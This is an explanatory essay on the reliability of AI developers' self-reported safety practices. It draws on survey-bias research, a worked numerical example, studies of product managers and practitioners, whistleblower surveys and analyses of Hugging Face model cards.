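# How much self-reported safety practices reveal about what AI developers do

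## How reports of safety practice can differ from practice

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems try to keep them from causing harm by testing models for dangerous abilities, filtering training data, reviewing code, restricting access and watching for misuse. Outsiders can observe little of this directly, so legislators, customers and researchers depend heavily on what the companies and their employees tell them. A self-report is a statement by a developer, or one of its employees, about the developer's own practices. Checking whether a self-report is accurate requires other kinds of evidence.

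Academic researchers mostly work from self-reports too. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of how companies handle fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns. Researchers held interviews in 106 of the studies and ran surveys in 28. Only three studies reported contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work, and only two included controlled experiments.

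### Forms of report and forms of evidence

In an anonymous survey, a researcher questions practitioners (people who design, build, test or manage AI systems at work) and publishes the answers without names. A firm answers a company questionnaire under its own name, so somebody there has to decide what the firm is willing to put on record. In a system card, or model card, a developer describes a model, its tests and its limits. Developers also publish safety frameworks, their rules for judging and responding to severe risks from their models. A framework mostly describes what the developer plans to do, but it becomes a report on practice once the developer adds that it is following the rules. Some laws require filings on the same subjects, and a false statement in a filing can bring a penalty as well as embarrassment.

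Much of the public argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Seven companies made eight voluntary pledges on AI safety in the 2023 White House commitments, and six companies voluntarily promised internal safety controls and outside auditors in the 2026 White House accord. A company's announcement that it has kept such a promise is also a self-report.

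Behavioral evidence consists of traces of what people did: code, logs, release dates, internal documents, test results and incident records. Some of it, such as an open code repository, is public from the start, while other evidence reaches outsiders only through a leak, a subpoena or an employee who hands over documents. Outsiders can also produce evidence by repeating a developer's test. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do, because too little effort makes a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within a company and see some internal material. This yields a mixture of behavioral evidence and self-report, since the evaluators read documents themselves but also rely on staff to explain them.

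Comparing a report with such evidence tests validity, meaning how well an answer or score measures the practice that readers take it to measure.

### Six sources of error

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* reports what looks like a large case of it. About 60% of students said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The two figures should be about the same, since every student is also somebody's peer. When the researchers asked undergraduates to explain the gap, they spoke of shame and of worry about seeming unable to do the work. KQED, a public broadcaster, pointed out that the students may instead have overestimated their peers' use, or may have both overestimated it and underreported their own. When people are asked whether they follow a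 safety practice, "yes" is the answer that makes them look good, and specialists are also subject to this pressure. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models), lists its participants' wish to appear competent among its limitations.

People also misjudge their own behavior without hiding anything. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared what chatbot users said about their use with the chat histories they then donated. It defines "oracle" uses as those in which someone asks the chatbot a subjective personal question. When an oracle use was among a person's top three in the chats, the person had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. Asking the chatbot to make a decision ranked third in the self-reports but first in the chats. Participants rated the analysis of their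 own data as accurate and often surprising, which suggests that many hadn't known how they used chatbots, though some embarrassment may have played a part. An engineer who estimates how much AI-written code she reviews faces the same difficulty.

The awareness-practice gap is the difference between knowing or endorsing a safety practice and carrying it out. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey on programming with AI assistance, all but one of the 116 respondents had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, yet only 25% said they read every line of such code before running it. The share was about 10 to 13% among people with up to seven years of experience and at least 50% among those with more, so the gap may narrow with experience, although a single survey cannot establish that. Companies show a similar pattern. Deng and colleagues found that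 recent studies describe practitioners as much more aware of responsible AI than studies from 2019 to 2022 did, but that day-to-day priorities often lagged behind. Some of the rise in awareness may be social desirability bias, because it is harder for interviewees to dismiss a topic once it has become respectable.

A true statement can mislead when its wording is vague. "We red-team our models" means that people deliberately attack the models to find weaknesses. This is true of a company that hires outside experts for months before each release, and also of one where two engineers spent an afternoon on one model last year. Researchers can ask narrower questions. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) asked practitioners to base most of their answers on one specific system they had worked on, so that they would describe concrete experiences rather than ideals.

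A respondent may answer honestly and carefully without knowing what happens across the whole company. Deng and colleagues describe AI development as spread over many teams and outside vendors. The makers of a general-purpose model may have no access to data on how people use the products that other firms build on it, and those firms may know little about how the model was developed. Cobbe and colleagues, whose 2023 interviews the review draws on, called this limit on what each firm can know an "accountability horizon". Similarly, an employee who says the company tests for a risk may be repeating what another team said.

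Nonresponse bias arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't, and recruitment can skew a sample before anyone has refused. Participants in *Between Rigor and Reality* came mainly from the researchers' own professional network and from replies to social media posts. People found that way are probably more engaged with safety work than their colleagues. The wider literature is also skewed by geography, since only nine of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from Asia. A more recent concern is automated responses. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with AI coding agents, warns that bots and AI agents can now complete online questionnaires with answers that are hard to tell from human ones.

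### Four claims in one sentence

A company might state, "We test our models for dangerous capabilities before release." A reader may take this to mean that the company has a testing policy, that staff follow it, that it covers every case, and that it works, in the sense that a dangerous model would fail the test and the company would then act. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

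A document can show that a policy exists, but it shows little about whether anyone follows it. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies that found companies in fields with privacy and antidiscrimination law, such as finance and healthcare, formally required fairness testing but rarely gave it systematic support or staff with the right expertise, and the testing stayed improvised. The reviewers warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organization adopts the committees, documents and reviews that regulators expect without changing what it does. They take the idea from legal scholarship, including Edelman's work on how employers expanded human-resources procedures in response to antidiscrimination law.

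A reported practice may not cover every case, and the exceptions are easy to overlook because they often seem sensible to the people who make them. Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they reviewed AI-written code strictly when it was going into production and more leniently when it was internal or experimental. An outsider who heard only "we review AI-written code" would not learn of this difference. Similarly, a company can truthfully say that it tests models before release even if its testing rule leaves out a model it uses only internally.

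The hardest claim to support is that a practice works. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 73.3% of respondents checked AI-written code by running it and looking at the output, but subtle bugs still got past nearly everyone in the survey. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue more broadly in *Security practices in AI development* that the routines companies built around red teaming and alignment (training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend) did more to make safety claims acceptable than the capabilities of these tools did. They also argue that developers can test the trustworthiness of general-purpose AI only imperfectly and cannot guarantee it. If so, even a thorough and honest report of testing supports a weaker conclusion than "the model is safe".

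### A worked example with 100 teams

Suppose 40 of 100 AI teams run a particular safety test. When a researcher asks, 95% of those 40 teams say they run it, but so do 30% of the other 60, for any mix of the reasons above. The lower half of the table also assumes that half of the teams that run the test answer the survey, but only a fifth of the others do.

| | Teams that test | Teams that do not | Total |
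| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All teams | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Say they test, if everyone answers | 38 | 18 | 56 |
| Answer the survey, if response is uneven | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Say they test, among those who answer | 19 | 3.6 (on average) | 22.6 |

If all 100 teams respond, 56% say they run the test, but only 40% do. Of the 56 teams that answer "yes", 38 (68%) really run it. A "no" is more reliable, since 42 of the 44 teams that answer "no" are correct.

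Write *p* for the true share of teams that test, *s* for the share of testers who say so, and *f* for the share of non-testers who say they test. The reported share *r* is then

*r* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

which here comes to 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.56. Anyone who knew *s* and *f* could recover the truth from *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). The trouble is that the survey supplies only *r*. Keep *s* at 95%, and a reported 56% fits a true share of 54% if *f* is 10%, or a true share of 13% if *f* is 50%. This is why Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of misreporting, accepted only studies that check each person's answer against a record for that same person. Without such records a researcher cannot separate the true "yes" answers from the false ones.

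Uneven response increases the error. Now 22.6 of 32 respondents, about 71%, say they test, but only 20 of the 32, or 62.5%, actually do. Of the total error of about 31 percentage points, 22.5 come from who answered and only about 8 from false answers. A better-worded question or a firmer promise of anonymity could remove at most those 8 points, unless it also changed who responded. An inspector who visited the teams that said "yes" would find that 84% of them really test, compared with 68% under full response, even though the survey's overall figure is less accurate.

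The pattern of answers in the example is plausible. Epidemiologists call *s* the sensitivity of a question and the share of non-testers who correctly say "no" its specificity, which is 70% in the example. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a study of maternal, newborn and child health care in rural China, compared women's survey answers with their health records and found moderate to high sensitivity and low to moderate specificity. Women reported distinctive events, such as a cesarean section, more accurately than most other kinds of care. By analogy, a team may remember a test that delayed a launch better than a weekly review.

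### What research on sensitive questions has found

The example assumes that non-testers give wrong answers far more often than testers do, and survey research gives good reason to expect that. In the standard review, *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan (2007) concluded that misreporting on topics such as illegal drug use, abortion and sexual behavior is quite common. It depends largely on the situation, varying with the survey's design and whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. They also found that misreporting is more or less motivated, since people edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble from third parties.

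Yan (2016), in *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, distinguishes questions that are sensitive to ask from questions that are sensitive to answer. Almost everyone dislikes being asked about income, while a question about voting bothers mainly people who did not vote. "Do you run this safety test?" resembles the voting question, because only teams that skip the test have a reason to answer falsely. Yan adds that people with something undesirable to report are also less likely to take part in a survey, so false answers and nonresponse can both make the test look more common than it is.

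Researchers disagree about how large the error in self-reports is. Bursztyn and colleagues found that self-reports of business tax evasion, social security fraud and cheating were more than 50% below the true figures. In a study of businesses in Uganda, 85% of tax evaders denied evading. For admired behavior such as voting, false claims were far more common than false denials. King (2022), in *The Influence of Social Desirability on Sexual Behavior Surveys*, likewise describes misreporting as pervasive and often extreme wherever researchers can check answers against facts. But Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, found smaller gaps when they compared direct questions with 30 years of list experiments, in which respondents reveal only how many items on a list apply to them. The two methods typically differed by less than 10 percentage points, and on some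 subjects by about zero.

The two findings are closer than they appear, because the 85% is a share of tax evaders alone, while Blair and colleagues measure bias in percentage points across all respondents. In the 100-team example, if one in six non-testing teams falsely answered "yes", the total would rise by 10 points. The topics also differ, since the list experiments include questions about prejudice, where the bias was close to zero. List experiments are an imperfect benchmark too, as Bursztyn and colleagues report that the method sometimes confuses respondents and fails to improve accuracy.

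Blair and colleagues offer a theory that is more useful for judging AI developers. They argue that this kind of bias arises only if four conditions all hold. The respondent must have an audience in mind, which may be their own conscience, and must believe that this audience can learn their answer. They must also believe that the audience prefers a particular answer, and expect some harm if they don't give it. An anonymous survey weakens the belief that the audience can learn the answer, though perhaps less than researchers hope. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postal code, gender and date of birth together identify 87% of Americans, and an employee with an unusual job at one of a handful of frontier developers may feel just as easy to identify.

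A company that fills in a questionnaire under its own name meets all four conditions. Customers and regulators will read the answer, their preference is obvious, and a "no" could lose the company business. On this theory, named corporate reports should be more prone to the bias than anonymous staff surveys. This is an extrapolation, because the research concerns individuals, and a company's answer may pass through several people, some of whom have reasons to be cautious. In a legally required filing, a false "yes" is also risky, which gives the company a reason to be accurate or vague.

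Survey designers have ways to reduce misreporting, with mixed success, but AI researchers have often skipped basic precautions. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, and the reviewers judged that loose use of that term created an illusion of representation. Thirty-eight reported no testing of their materials before data collection. Only nine included materials such as the questionnaire or interview guide, so readers of the other papers often cannot check exactly what was asked. The reviewers also ran their own pilot survey in six countries. While they were preparing it, an adviser told them that in Japan a request for "stories" could bring in either facts or gossip. These findings concern surveys of the public, not practitioners, but the meanings of terms such as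 "evaluation", "safeguard" and "red team" probably vary at least as much between companies, so respondents would interpret an untested question about them in different ways.

### Why behavioral evidence can mislead too

Records of behavior are incomplete. A log captures only what passes through the software that keeps it, so it has no entry when an engineer talks a colleague out of a risky change over lunch. A public repository omits tests that a company runs in private. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that nobody carried out a safety practice, unless the practice would almost certainly have left one.

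Someone has usually selected the records, too. A leaker picks the documents that seem most damning, and a company releases the ones that reflect well on it. Incident records also include only the incidents somebody noticed and wrote down, so a company that monitors its models closely may record more failures than a careless competitor.

Even complete records need interpretation. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares survey answers with two years of logs from programmers' editing software. Of the survey respondents, 48.4% said that AI tools had improved the quality of their code, and 9.7% said it had declined. The logs showed no significant trend in how often AI users debugged their code, while people who did not use AI debugged less over time. The AI users may have overestimated the improvement. But a steady amount of debugging could also mean that they wrote much more code with the same number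 of faults, or that they checked it more carefully. Debugging is only a rough proxy for quality, and the logs don't show which explanation is right. Approval logs also need interpretation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* treats approving an agent's action without close review as a habit, not a mistake, because it can be reasonable when the action is familiar or carries little risk.

Political scientists have long had a similar argument about why more people say they voted than official records confirm. Some researchers blame the records, because a clerk's error or a failed match can make an honest voter appear to have misreported. *Validation*, a study that used a commercial firm's data to match survey answers to voting records, tested this explanation with measures of record quality for individuals, counties and states. Record quality hardly predicted who appeared to have misreported,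 which suggests that the respondents were the source of the discrepancy. Few comparisons between what AI developers report and what they do have included a similar check on the records.

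## Surveys of people who build AI systems

Researchers who survey practitioners rarely have records to check the answers against, so readers have to judge the results by how the questions were worded, who answered, and whether the answers are consistent with one another. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail about its survey of product managers for readers to make all three checks.

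### Product managers and generative AI

Product managers set priorities for software teams and prepare products for release. Smith and colleagues studied what helps them use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) responsibly and what stops them. The researchers surveyed 303 people and separately interviewed 25 product managers. Google funded the research.

The survey respondents came from Prolific, a website whose members take part in studies for pay, and each received $4 for about 15 minutes. Prolific advertised the survey only to members who had listed product management as their field, but just 49% of respondents described themselves as product managers. Another 24% worked in product marketing, and the rest were designers, engineers or had other roles. About a fifth worked in information technology, and others worked in manufacturing, retail or finance.

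People qualified for the survey if they used generative AI at work, even just a chatbot, or built it into products. The main results pool people who develop AI products with people who might only use ChatGPT to draft advertisements.

The researchers asked, "Do you take any of the following actions when using gen AI tools?" Respondents could tick as many as applied.

| Practice | Share of respondents |
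| --- | --- |
| Consider and protect data privacy | 46.9% |
| Take training in ethical or responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Ask about the data or model to understand its limits | 38.3% |
| Build in transparency, such as documentation | 30.7% |
| Use methods that help explain the model's behavior | 30.4% |
| Test for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Conduct audits of the tools | 25.4% |
| Conduct adversarial testing or red teaming | 14.2% |
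| No actions taken | 19.8% |

Smith and colleagues reported that about 80% of respondents had adopted at least one of eight practices. That figure includes anyone whose only practice was a training course. Fewer than half of respondents had adopted any given practice, and respondents ticked an average of 2.6.

The share of respondents who report at least one practice also depends heavily on how much their answers overlap and which practices the survey lists. With the same share for each practice, the figure could have been as low as 46.9%, if everyone who ticked any practice had also ticked data privacy, or as high as 100%, if respondents' choices had overlapped less. If the survey had listed only audits and red teaming, the same answers would have produced a figure between 25.4% and 39.6%. Adding easy practices to the list can raise the figure but cannot lower it.

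### What a tick leaves open

The questionnaire did not define "conduct audits of the gen AI tools" or give a time period, so a tick could mean an outside firm's examination or one quick check months earlier. It is also unclear whose audits count, because the question is about what "you" do, but one option, "No actions taken (to my knowledge)", suggests that respondents could answer for their team or company. Respondents could elaborate in an open follow-up question, but the results count every tick equally.

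The most common practice, considering data privacy, can also involve very different amounts of effort. Smith and colleagues note that it can be as simple as reading a model's terms of service or, more likely, having an AI tool summarize them.

Low figures are especially sensitive to false "yes" answers. Suppose 95% of the people who really audit their tools tick the box. If 10% of everyone else also ticks it, the formula from the worked example turns the reported 25.4% into a true share of about 18%. If 20% of everyone else ticks it, the true share is only about 7%. Nobody knows which is closer, because the researchers could not observe the respondents at work, a limitation they acknowledge.

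Some of the survey answers can be checked against each other without outside records. Asked about obstacles to responsible use, 76.57% of respondents ticked a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like, and 27.39% ticked "none". Those shares add up to almost 104%, so unless the published table contains an error, at least 12 of the 303 respondents said both that they faced this obstacle and that they faced none. That is a small group, but it suggests that some respondents ticked options without reading them closely. The 76.57% figure matters more because, if most people were unsure what responsible use meant, they probably also differed over which of their own activities belonged on the list of practices.

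Smith and colleagues then compared practices across workplaces and found that leadership commitment, written principles and company policies were each associated with more of every practice. The largest effect was for red teaming, which respondents had 14.44 times the odds of reporting if their employer had a policy on generative AI. The paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes some practices as up to fourteen times more likely under favorable conditions, because 14.44 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 5% of respondents without a policy reported red teaming, 14.44 times the odds would mean about 43% of those with one did, roughly nine times the share.

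A more serious problem is that each respondent reported both the policy and the practices in the same sitting. Someone who wants to describe their workplace as responsible will tick both, which would create a correlation even if policies had no effect on practices.

The 25 interviews suggest how an honest person might get an answer wrong. One product manager said that a launch involved so many teams and so much bureaucracy that he was "just trusting my colleagues" to have approved the tool. Another said that many people don't know what to test or why, and that promotions depended on shipping products. The researchers concluded that product managers mostly uphold standards set by senior leaders rather than judge for themselves what is ethical. If that is right, they may not be able to report reliably on testing that other teams do.

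The interviewees were a different kind of sample from the survey respondents. A large technology company in California invited its employees and partners, with a promise that it would not see the data, and the researchers found more people through email and referrals. All 25 interviewees lived in the United States, and 80% worked in technology. Smith and colleagues warn that referrals may have brought in people who already cared about responsible AI.

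### Involvement that comes too late to matter

A survey can show that developers follow a practice without showing whether they do so early enough to change anything. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* addresses this by combining a survey with interviews and comparing both with 56 guidance documents from 29 organizations, including governments, international bodies and civil society groups. The researchers used the documents to identify five expected benefits of involving the people a system affects, such as better anticipation of risks and a shift of decision-making power toward those people. They then investigated whether current practice could deliver these benefits.

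Of the 130 practitioners who completed the survey, 99 came from Prolific and 31 from the researchers' networks on LinkedIn, Twitter and Reddit. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers filtered for related skills, such as coding or interface design, and added screening questions about AI experience. This was sensible, but the screening also relied on self-reports, from people who would be paid only if they passed. The respondents were 82% male and 84% European, and 78% had worked on AI systems for three years or less.

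Of the respondents, 58% said they involved typical end users and 23% said they involved outside domain experts. Only 4% involved the general public, although 28% expected their system to affect it. Similarly, 11% involved people who would be affected without using the system, although 32% expected to affect such people. There was no statistically significant link between expecting to affect a group and involving it. A general question such as "Do you involve stakeholders?" would not have revealed these differences, and would probably have produced a reassuringly high figure.

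The most common methods in the survey were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%). In interviews with ten people who had volunteered at the end of the survey, eight said that outsiders mostly came in at later stages, once there was something to show them. None of the ten described choosing a system's objective together with its users or other affected people, and nearly all said that managers or a client had set it.

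Interviewees also gave reasons for not wanting to hear from stakeholders. Eight said the findings could conflict with commercial interests, and seven said they could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed. One reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Nearly half said the difficult part was persuading the company to act on what they had learned. This was less clear from the survey, in which 23% named the company's attitude as a barrier.

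Ten volunteers cannot show how common such pressure is. The survey sample was also skewed, because the researchers recruited with the term "stakeholder involvement" and probably attracted people who favored it. They argue that less interested practitioners would show even weaker practice. This is reasonable, and it makes the 4% figure for public involvement more convincing, because the skew should have raised it. By the same reasoning, the 58% for end users is probably too high.

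### What the 161 studies rest on

Deng and colleagues' review, which includes the stakeholder study, shows how common such studies are. The literature is young. The reviewers found two papers from 2019 and 49 from 2024, and they stopped collecting in August 2025. Interview studies averaged 27 participants. Surveys averaged 201, but sizes varied widely, and some had around 1,000 respondents. The product manager survey is therefore larger than most. Another 26 papers used workshops, typically with about a dozen people.

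The participants were mostly Western, though the review's figures for the United States are inconsistent. In one passage, 130 of the 161 papers, about 80%, included people from the United States. In another, only 38.42% of the studies recruited there. The reviewers also note that researchers have concentrated on machine-learning engineers, responsible-AI specialists and user-experience researchers. The reviewers call for more work on product managers, lawyers, executives, compliance officers and procurement staff, many of whom decide whether a safety practice gets time and money.

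Startups in these studies had more trouble supporting responsible-AI work than large technology companies did, because they put survival first and had no teams dedicated to it. The literature covers frontier developers so little that Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as subjects for future research. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict or classify, and the reviewers say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI.

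Very few of the studies observed people at work. Three used contextual inquiry (1.9% of the total), and adding the two with controlled experiments brings the share to 3.1%. A generous count that also includes every workshop would reach at most 19%, but workshop participants usually perform a task that researchers have set, not their everyday work. The share that observed everyday work is probably about 2%, or slightly more, since the review also describes a field study of documentation that may not be among the three. Deng and colleagues accepted only studies with human participants, so the count excludes research that examined only code or documents.

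The reviewers found that many papers report the same obstacles. More than 120 papers report that companies give responsible-AI work less priority than other development. A similar number report that practitioners lack the expertise or training for it, and more than 100 report that the available tools and guidelines are too abstract to apply. People described understaffed teams and deadlines that allowed only superficial testing for bias. Some feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

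This agreement is good evidence that practitioners experience these problems, but weaker evidence that the problems explain what companies do, because nearly all of the papers rely on practitioners' own accounts. It is easier to tell an interviewer that management gave you no time than that you weren't interested. Still, the complaints come from many roles, countries and years, and outsiders could check some of them, such as those about team size.

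The review also gives reason for caution about figures like the 30.0% for bias testing. Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that a model was fair. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious model behavior. The people in both studies could truthfully have ticked "conduct fairness/bias testing" or "use explainability methods".

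### Asking the same people about awareness and practice

To measure the gap between awareness and practice, researchers need to ask the same respondents about both. If they compare an awareness survey from one year with a practice survey from another, they may mistake a difference between samples for the gap. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* avoided this problem in its study of the review of AI-written code. Recent attempts to measure the gap for responsible AI more broadly have used small or unusual samples.

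*The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) asked practitioners what they knew about ethics in general, AI ethics and the ethics of autonomous driving, and how ethics came up in their projects. Respondents said they had some knowledge and that ethical questions tended to arise late in a project. The paper concludes, in line with earlier research, that practitioners acknowledge the importance of ethics but don't account for it in their work. Only nine people responded, and only seven of them answered every question. With nine respondents, one person changes any percentage by 11 points, so the finding adds little to the larger studies it agrees with.

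*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) uses a more promising design. The researchers narrowed 4,787 public software projects involving machine learning to 85 that explicitly showed responsible-AI principles in their implementation. They then sent the contributors a survey asking whether they were familiar with responsible AI, whether they currently practiced it and which principles they applied. Because the projects are public, a researcher could in principle compare each person's answers with that person's code. However, the results could not represent the profession, because contributors to projects chosen for showing these principles should have a much smaller gap between what they report and what they do than other developers.

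*Trustworthy AI in practice*, an older study by Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), had a similar problem. The researchers gathered 23 survey responses and 11 interviews by emailing their own contacts and asking them to pass the invitation on. They sought people who knew at least the basics of trustworthy AI or had dealt with it at work. This makes sense for a study of what such people need, but it excludes practitioners who have never heard of the subject. Unlike Smith and colleagues, the researchers gave respondents a definition of each principle before asking about it. Even so, only 13 of the 34 participants said they had encountered fairness in their projects, compared with 20 for privacy, and the researchers suspected that some people had failed to recognize fairness issues when they met them. If so, surveys can miss low awareness, because people cannot report a problem they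 don't notice.

Open answers also have to be interpreted, and people can interpret them differently. Two of Baldassarre's colleagues independently sorted the interview passages into categories, and their agreement was only 0.259 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They then discussed the differences and settled on a common list, which is normal practice, but a reader who sees only the final themes can't tell how much the two had disagreed.

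The best evidence that awareness has changed comes from interviewing the same people more than once. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners reported a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously. This result cannot be due to a change in the sample, though it could reflect a change in what people feel they ought to say.

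Nonresponse is difficult to assess in most of this work. Calculating a response rate requires knowing how many people were invited, and an advertisement on Prolific or LinkedIn does not provide that number. The stakeholder researchers started with 149 participants and kept 130, or 87%, after removing 17 who did not finish and two who answered implausibly fast. That 87% is a completion rate, so it does not account for practitioners who saw the invitation and did not respond. The usual margin of error does not account for nonresponse either. For the 25.4% who reported audits, it would be about 5 points either way if the 303 respondents were a random sample of product managers, but they were not.

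### Private work and anonymous staff

Surveys are still worth using because they can reach private safety work that leaves no record for outsiders to examine. Smith and colleagues point out that self-reports let them include many organizations, when observing people at work would probably have limited them to a few. Only the people involved can explain why they skipped a test, and their reasons matter to anyone who wants to change that behavior.

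Anonymous respondents also report things that a company would be unlikely to publicize. A fifth of the product manager sample reported no responsible-AI practice. In the stakeholder study, many practitioners said their own systems would affect people nobody had consulted. As in the 100-team example, such answers deserve more trust than flattering ones. But an unticked box is less informative than an explicit "no", because the respondent may have overlooked the box.

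This argument matters most for frontier developers, where outsiders see the least and the stakes are highest. Less formal evidence gives it some support. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, covered a government-commissioned report for which workers at leading AI companies had described significant safety concerns that the companies were not publicizing. Those conversations could not show what share of employees had the same concerns, and people who are worried are more likely to talk.

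The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has tried to reach staff at frontier AI companies more systematically. It developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which reporting channels exist. AIWI has promised a report. Because the survey is about whether people can raise problems, even a large response would provide little evidence about which safety tests a company runs.

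The survey's design addresses social desirability bias. AIWI tells employees that it will not compare or rank companies, so making an employer look better or worse achieves nothing. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works. But anonymity makes it hard to keep out impostors. AIWI tries to do so by controlling how people reach the survey, asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and looking for contradictory responses. It also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, but the same page promises "no metadata collection". The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a nervous employee might notice the apparent contradiction and decide not to take the survey.

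*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses other reasons staff might censor themselves in front of outside reviewers. Some may fear that talking would breach a confidentiality agreement. The paper also cites evidence that people can behave dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and suggests that the release of a model or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward. Anonymity does not remove this motive, because an employee who owns shares gains from a good impression even if nobody knows who gave it. The paper recommends private interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous, along with clear explanations of what they may legally disclose.

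Staff may also be poorly informed about their own company. According to *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a campaign statement based partly on interviews with current and former insiders at frontier companies, many employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system. The statement gives no figure, and it comes from campaigners who want the policies published. If it is broadly right, a company could truthfully report having a channel for safety concerns that much of its staff couldn't describe, and a survey is one of the few ways to find that out.

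Another obstacle is access to practitioners, which Deng and colleagues name as a major constraint on research. Some companies actively resist outside contact with their staff. When AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* connects the letter to a campaign that had asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels. Companies that discourage such contact will probably be underrepresented in any survey of frontier staff, and their employees may have the most to report.

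## Code repositories, model cards and work logs

A public code repository is an online folder that holds a project's files and a history of changes to them, and anyone can examine it without the developer's cooperation. GitHub hosts repositories for all kinds of software, while Hugging Face specializes in AI models and displays the developer's model card on each model's main page. The card is a self-report, but the files and change history are evidence of what the developer did. Researchers can collect both for thousands of projects at once.

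### What a public repository can show

Test code shows that somebody wrote a test, and published results of automatic runs show that the test ran and whether the software passed. A script that compares a model's error rates for men and women is better evidence of a bias check than a sentence calling the model fair. Issue threads show which problems users reported and whether developers dealt with them.

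File formats are useful evidence because few developers choose them to impress a reader. Files in some older model formats can run hidden code on the computer of anyone who opens them. A newer format, safetensors, avoids this by storing little more than the model's numbers. Researchers can count the projects that use it without asking developers. Many developers may use it only because their tools do so by default, and so follow a safety practice without knowing it.

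The dates of changes can show whether a warning was there when a model was released or was added only after a complaint. But a recent edit does not mean the model was recently tested. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that maintainers of models on Hugging Face mostly manage output data and descriptive information, not code. As a model ages, changes to the model itself become rarer relative to edits to its documentation and settings.

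### How a repository study works

Researchers first decide which projects to include. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) started from all 370 Hugging Face models with more than 5,000 monthly downloads. The researchers drew 20 model cards at random from the top 100 and 30 from the rest, then added cards from GitHub and removed duplicates and false matches by hand. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), which compares model cards with ethical guidelines, uses ten. Five came from a group of 22 that earlier studies had praised, and five from the 30 models trending on Hugging Face. Such a sample can show whether even good cards fall short of the guidelines, but it is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

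Next, the researchers sort the contents into categories, a step they call coding. People can read 50 cards, but larger studies use software to search for keywords. The search has to cover the full text because section titles don't always show what a section contains. A section called "Model Trained Using AutoTrain", for example, may contain a figure for carbon emissions.

The last step is to check the coding, ideally by having people label a sample of the same text and comparing their labels with the software's. Large studies often use a weaker check. One team reported that its keywords had assigned a category to 89.5% of sections and took this as validation, but that figure counts every labeled section, whether or not the label was right.

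### The 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the model cards on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. Of the 74,970 models on the site, 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The data are from two months before the release of ChatGPT, so they describe an earlier period of AI development.

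| Section of the card | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers who wrote a model card usually described how they had trained the model, but far fewer described how well it worked or where it failed. Including models without cards lowers these shares further, and only about 7.5% of all models on the site had a limitations section. However, most people download popular models, which had better documentation.

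Liang and colleagues also found that the share of cards with a limitations section was falling by roughly 0.3 percentage points a week, after accounting for model type. They interpreted this as growing reluctance to discuss limitations. But the number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, and an influx of hobbyists who wrote short cards could have produced the same trend without any developer becoming more reluctant.

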